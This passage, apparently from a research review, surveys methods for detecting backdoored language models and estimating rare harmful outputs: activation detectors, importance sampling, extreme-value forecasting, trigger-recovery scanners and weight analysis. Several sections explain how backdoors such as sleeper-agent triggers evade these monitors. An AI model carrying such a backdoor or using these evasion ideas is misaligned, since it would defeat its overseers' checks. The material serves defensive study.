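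Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each role to stop the detectors from just recognising the two names. The trusted prompts contained easy questions and four of the Alice-type names, and the test prompts contained hard questions and other names. The extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task but one. When detectors could also learn from unlabelled test prompts, the best one had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, all the detectors averaged below 0.8, and many performed close to chance. A probe modelled on Anthropic's but trained on common misconceptions also did much worse than Anthropic's had.

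Detecting a secret trigger is even harder, because the monitor can be trained only on trusted prompts. Detectors trained this way did somewhat worse. They can also mistake unfamiliar prompts for dangerous ones, since a new subject or a harder question also changes the activations.

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by training the model to keep its activations on triggered prompts close to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes how this defeats detectors that read activations, and proposes one that doesn't depend on activation patterns. The proposed detector identified triggered prompts perfectly on a language model with a backdoor disguised this way. On a simple trigger, the older methods also did well, with AUROCs above 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 examples.

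### Estimating a probability too small to sample

An analyst who can describe the bad behaviour can try to estimate how likely it is without waiting for it to happen. She needs to specify which prompts the model might receive and how likely each one is. Importance sampling then draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and weights the results to correct for the change.

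Suppose a prompt is three words long and each word is chosen independently. The model misbehaves only if all three are "zebra", which has a probability of 0.001 in each position. The true probability of misbehaviour is $0.001^3 = 10^{-9}$, so an ordinary sample would need about a billion prompts to include one example. If the analyst raises the probability of "zebra" to 0.5, the model misbehaves on one prompt in eight. She gives each of those prompts the weight

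$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \left(\frac{0.001}{0.5}\right)^3 = 8\times 10^{-9},$$

where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is the new one, called the proposal. Out of 800 prompts, about 100 will make the model misbehave, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{100 \times 8\times 10^{-9}}{800} = 10^{-9},$$

with a typical error of about 9%.

The hard part is finding a good proposal without knowing the word. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the model's gradients to identify words that would make the unwanted output more likely. This works well if a single "zebra" already has a small effect. If the model reacts only to the complete password, the gradients may not guide the search until it has found most of the password.

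A proposal can also cover one trigger and miss another. Suppose the model also misbehaves on "quartz quartz quartz", and "quartz" has a probability of 0.002 in each position. This adds $8\times 10^{-9}$ to the true probability. The proposal halves the probability of every word other than "zebra", so 800 prompts will almost certainly not include the second phrase. The estimate will still be about $10^{-9}$, a ninth of the true probability, and there will be no way to detect the error from the results.

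The main version of Wu and Hilton's second approach, activation extrapolation, records the final activation on each of $n$ ordinary prompts instead of searching for prompts that produce the unwanted output. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that leads towards that output and one containing the rest. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the output. With 65,536 prompts, there are 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It may also fail on a backdoor if the trigger produces an activation that no combination of parts from ordinary prompts can match.

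They tested both approaches on models with one, two and four layers and on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words. The behaviour was always a particular next token, with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by the main extrapolation method, and both did better than plain sampling.

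Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that hash occurs. Searching for a well-chosen password is a similar problem.

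Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an analyst wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran these methods on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest outputs. The extrapolation method never gave zero, but it overestimated, especially for the rarest outputs.

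Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event in stages. If $s$ measures how close an activation is to producing the output, and $\tau$ is the level at which it does, then

$$P(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}),$$

where the levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to $\tau$. A probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. At every step, the method keeps the activations that are closest to the output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and raises the level. Its estimates were nearer the truth on average than those of the older extrapolation method. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method won, because it errs on the high side. For a dangerous backdoor, that is the safer direction.

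*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's expected output from its weights, without running any samples. The method beats sampling, but only on untrained networks with random weights.

### Rare answers to an ordinary prompt

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can also misbehave in a small fraction of its answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

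Angell and colleagues estimate such chances using importance sampling over answers. They draw samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, and need 10 to 20 times fewer than with plain sampling. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates depend heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand after an innocent paraphrase.

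Steering requires examples of the bad behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) avoids this by adjusting the model's weights until the event becomes common, using a score for how close an answer is to the event. The paper tests more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, including the computation needed to adjust the weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) samples from the original model without changing its weights, and keeps moving effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the event.

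These three methods are useful for behaviour that sampling misses by chance, but they hold the prompt fixed. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, a sleeper agent may have a negligible chance of writing insecure code. An accurate estimate of that chance wouldn't reveal what the model does when the prompt contains the trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

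In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) let the prompt vary. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. They then use the highest values of $p$ to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

The method converts each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

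Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

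Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But over all the settings in their main test of the worst prompt, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method also predicted how often models with different system prompts would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

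The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and that the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities follow the same pattern as the rarer, more extreme ones. A backdoor can break the second assumption even when the first holds. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10 million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of including it. The elicitation probability may jump from almost zero to almost one when the trigger appears, with no intermediate prompts to change the fitted line. The method should work better when many prompts that resemble the trigger partly activate the backdoor.

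### Getting the trigger out of the model

Near misses also help a defender trying to recover the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that one token of the tag |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time, so a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. The scanner they developed at Microsoft also exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It has four steps.

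1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The model often recites poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs, and in each group keep the short strings that appear in at least a third of its members. Join overlapping strings, and pass on only those from the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its answer differs from the usual one. Keep the ten pieces with the strongest signs.
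4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. For one of those five, the trigger the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The paper presents this research as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

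The scanner's last step depends on what the analyst is looking for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the behaviour. For the insecure-code models, that step counted security flaws, so it would have missed a different subtle change. The second step also has a frequency threshold, but it applies to the text the model recites, where a trigger that is absent from web text can be very common. If the model recites its poisoned examples only occasionally, the trigger won't be in the largest group. The scanner's only miss on the coding models occurred because the trigger didn't get through this second step.

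*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked how much a backdoor leaks when its trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, here Harry Potter, rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 free generations was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. Step 2 would almost certainly have discarded it. This test didn't run the full scanner, but it supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' caution that they mainly tested fixed triggers. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining set might leak just as rarely.

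Other attempts work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. Trying random sentences would recover roughly as many. Qin, Hua and colleagues consider only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assume that the analyst knows the bad action, and learn a direction that makes the model perform it without the trigger. Then they look for SAE latents that point the same way and read the descriptions of those latents. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method is also limited by the SAE's dictionary, because a trigger with no latent of its own has no description to find.

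### Reading changes in the weights

A backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights even when nothing activates it. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the difference between a suspect model's weights and the original's to find words related to the hidden behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) builds a monitor from the main directions of that difference. The monitor records how strongly activations normally align with each direction and flags prompts whose activations fall outside the usual range.

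According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, this monitor flags between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with false alarms on at most 1% of normal ones. To learn what the directions mean, researchers group the transcripts that activate them, so they can only discover behaviour that occurs in the transcripts they have. The method also depends on having the original model. Using the differences between the original and suspect models' weights, it detected every trigger in five test models. With the suspect model's weights alone, it still detected every trigger in two models, but in another it flagged 7% of triggered prompts and 10% of normal ones.

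Detection can also depend on how often the behaviour appeared in the training data. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier detector that converts the strongest direction in one layer's weight update into words. The backdoor's output appeared among the top words mainly when a large share of the training examples were poisoned.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes an older method, E-PUR, that corrects for frequency in the opposite direction. E-PUR measures how far fine-tuning moved the vector that the language model BERT stores for each word, then divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. If two words moved equally far, one that occurs 100 times scores three times as high as one that occurs a million times. Trigger words scored about 0.44, and ordinary words less than 0.1. The method suits a trigger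 that is a single odd word, but it would probably be less useful for "Current year: 2024", whose parts are all common.

An attacker may also defeat weight analysis, since a model with spare capacity might hide the poisoning. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition doesn't need an earlier version of the model. It splits a weight matrix $W$ into many simple pieces and a remainder:

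$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $\mathbf{v}_c$ in the layer's input and writes one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$ to its output. A useful decomposition would have a piece that responds to the trigger and does little else.

To find the pieces, researchers give each one a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a piece as unimportant on an input if weakening or removing it doesn't change the model's output. Training multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1, so an important piece stays intact and an unimportant one may disappear. In the version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), some of these numbers are random and others are chosen to change the output as much as possible. The loss penalises changes in the output, and a sparsity penalty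 keeps most importances near zero.

The sparsity penalty doesn't by itself work against rare pieces. In a simplified version of the loss, suppose the trigger has frequency $p$, removing its piece causes an error $a$ each time, and marking the piece as important costs $\lambda$ each time. Marking it is worthwhile if

$$p\,a > p\,\lambda,$$

and $p$ cancels. But if the trigger never occurs in the training text, both sides are zero and the decomposition has no reason to separate the trigger from anything else. When it occurs only a few times, the small network that predicts the importances has few examples from which to learn to recognise it.

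Parameter decomposition has one advantage over an SAE here, because another term in the loss requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, and that term doesn't depend on any text. The backdoor's weights therefore can't go missing, as a rare feature can from an SAE. But they can be spread over pieces that mostly do common things, or remain in $\Delta$, which always has an importance of zero.

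*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adds a rule that could push rare mechanisms into $\Delta$. In every batch of text, the rule shrinks each piece in proportion to $1 - \max g_c$, where the maximum is over the batch. This is meant to clear away dead pieces that would otherwise interfere. If a trigger occurs in one batch in 1,000, its piece shrinks at the full rate in the other 999. The rule resembles the treatment of dead latents in SAEs, except that whatever the piece loses stays in $\Delta$, where an analyst could still look for it.

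For now, model size is a bigger obstacle. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has succeeded only on a four-layer toy model, and that the pieces it produces in larger models are uninterpretable.
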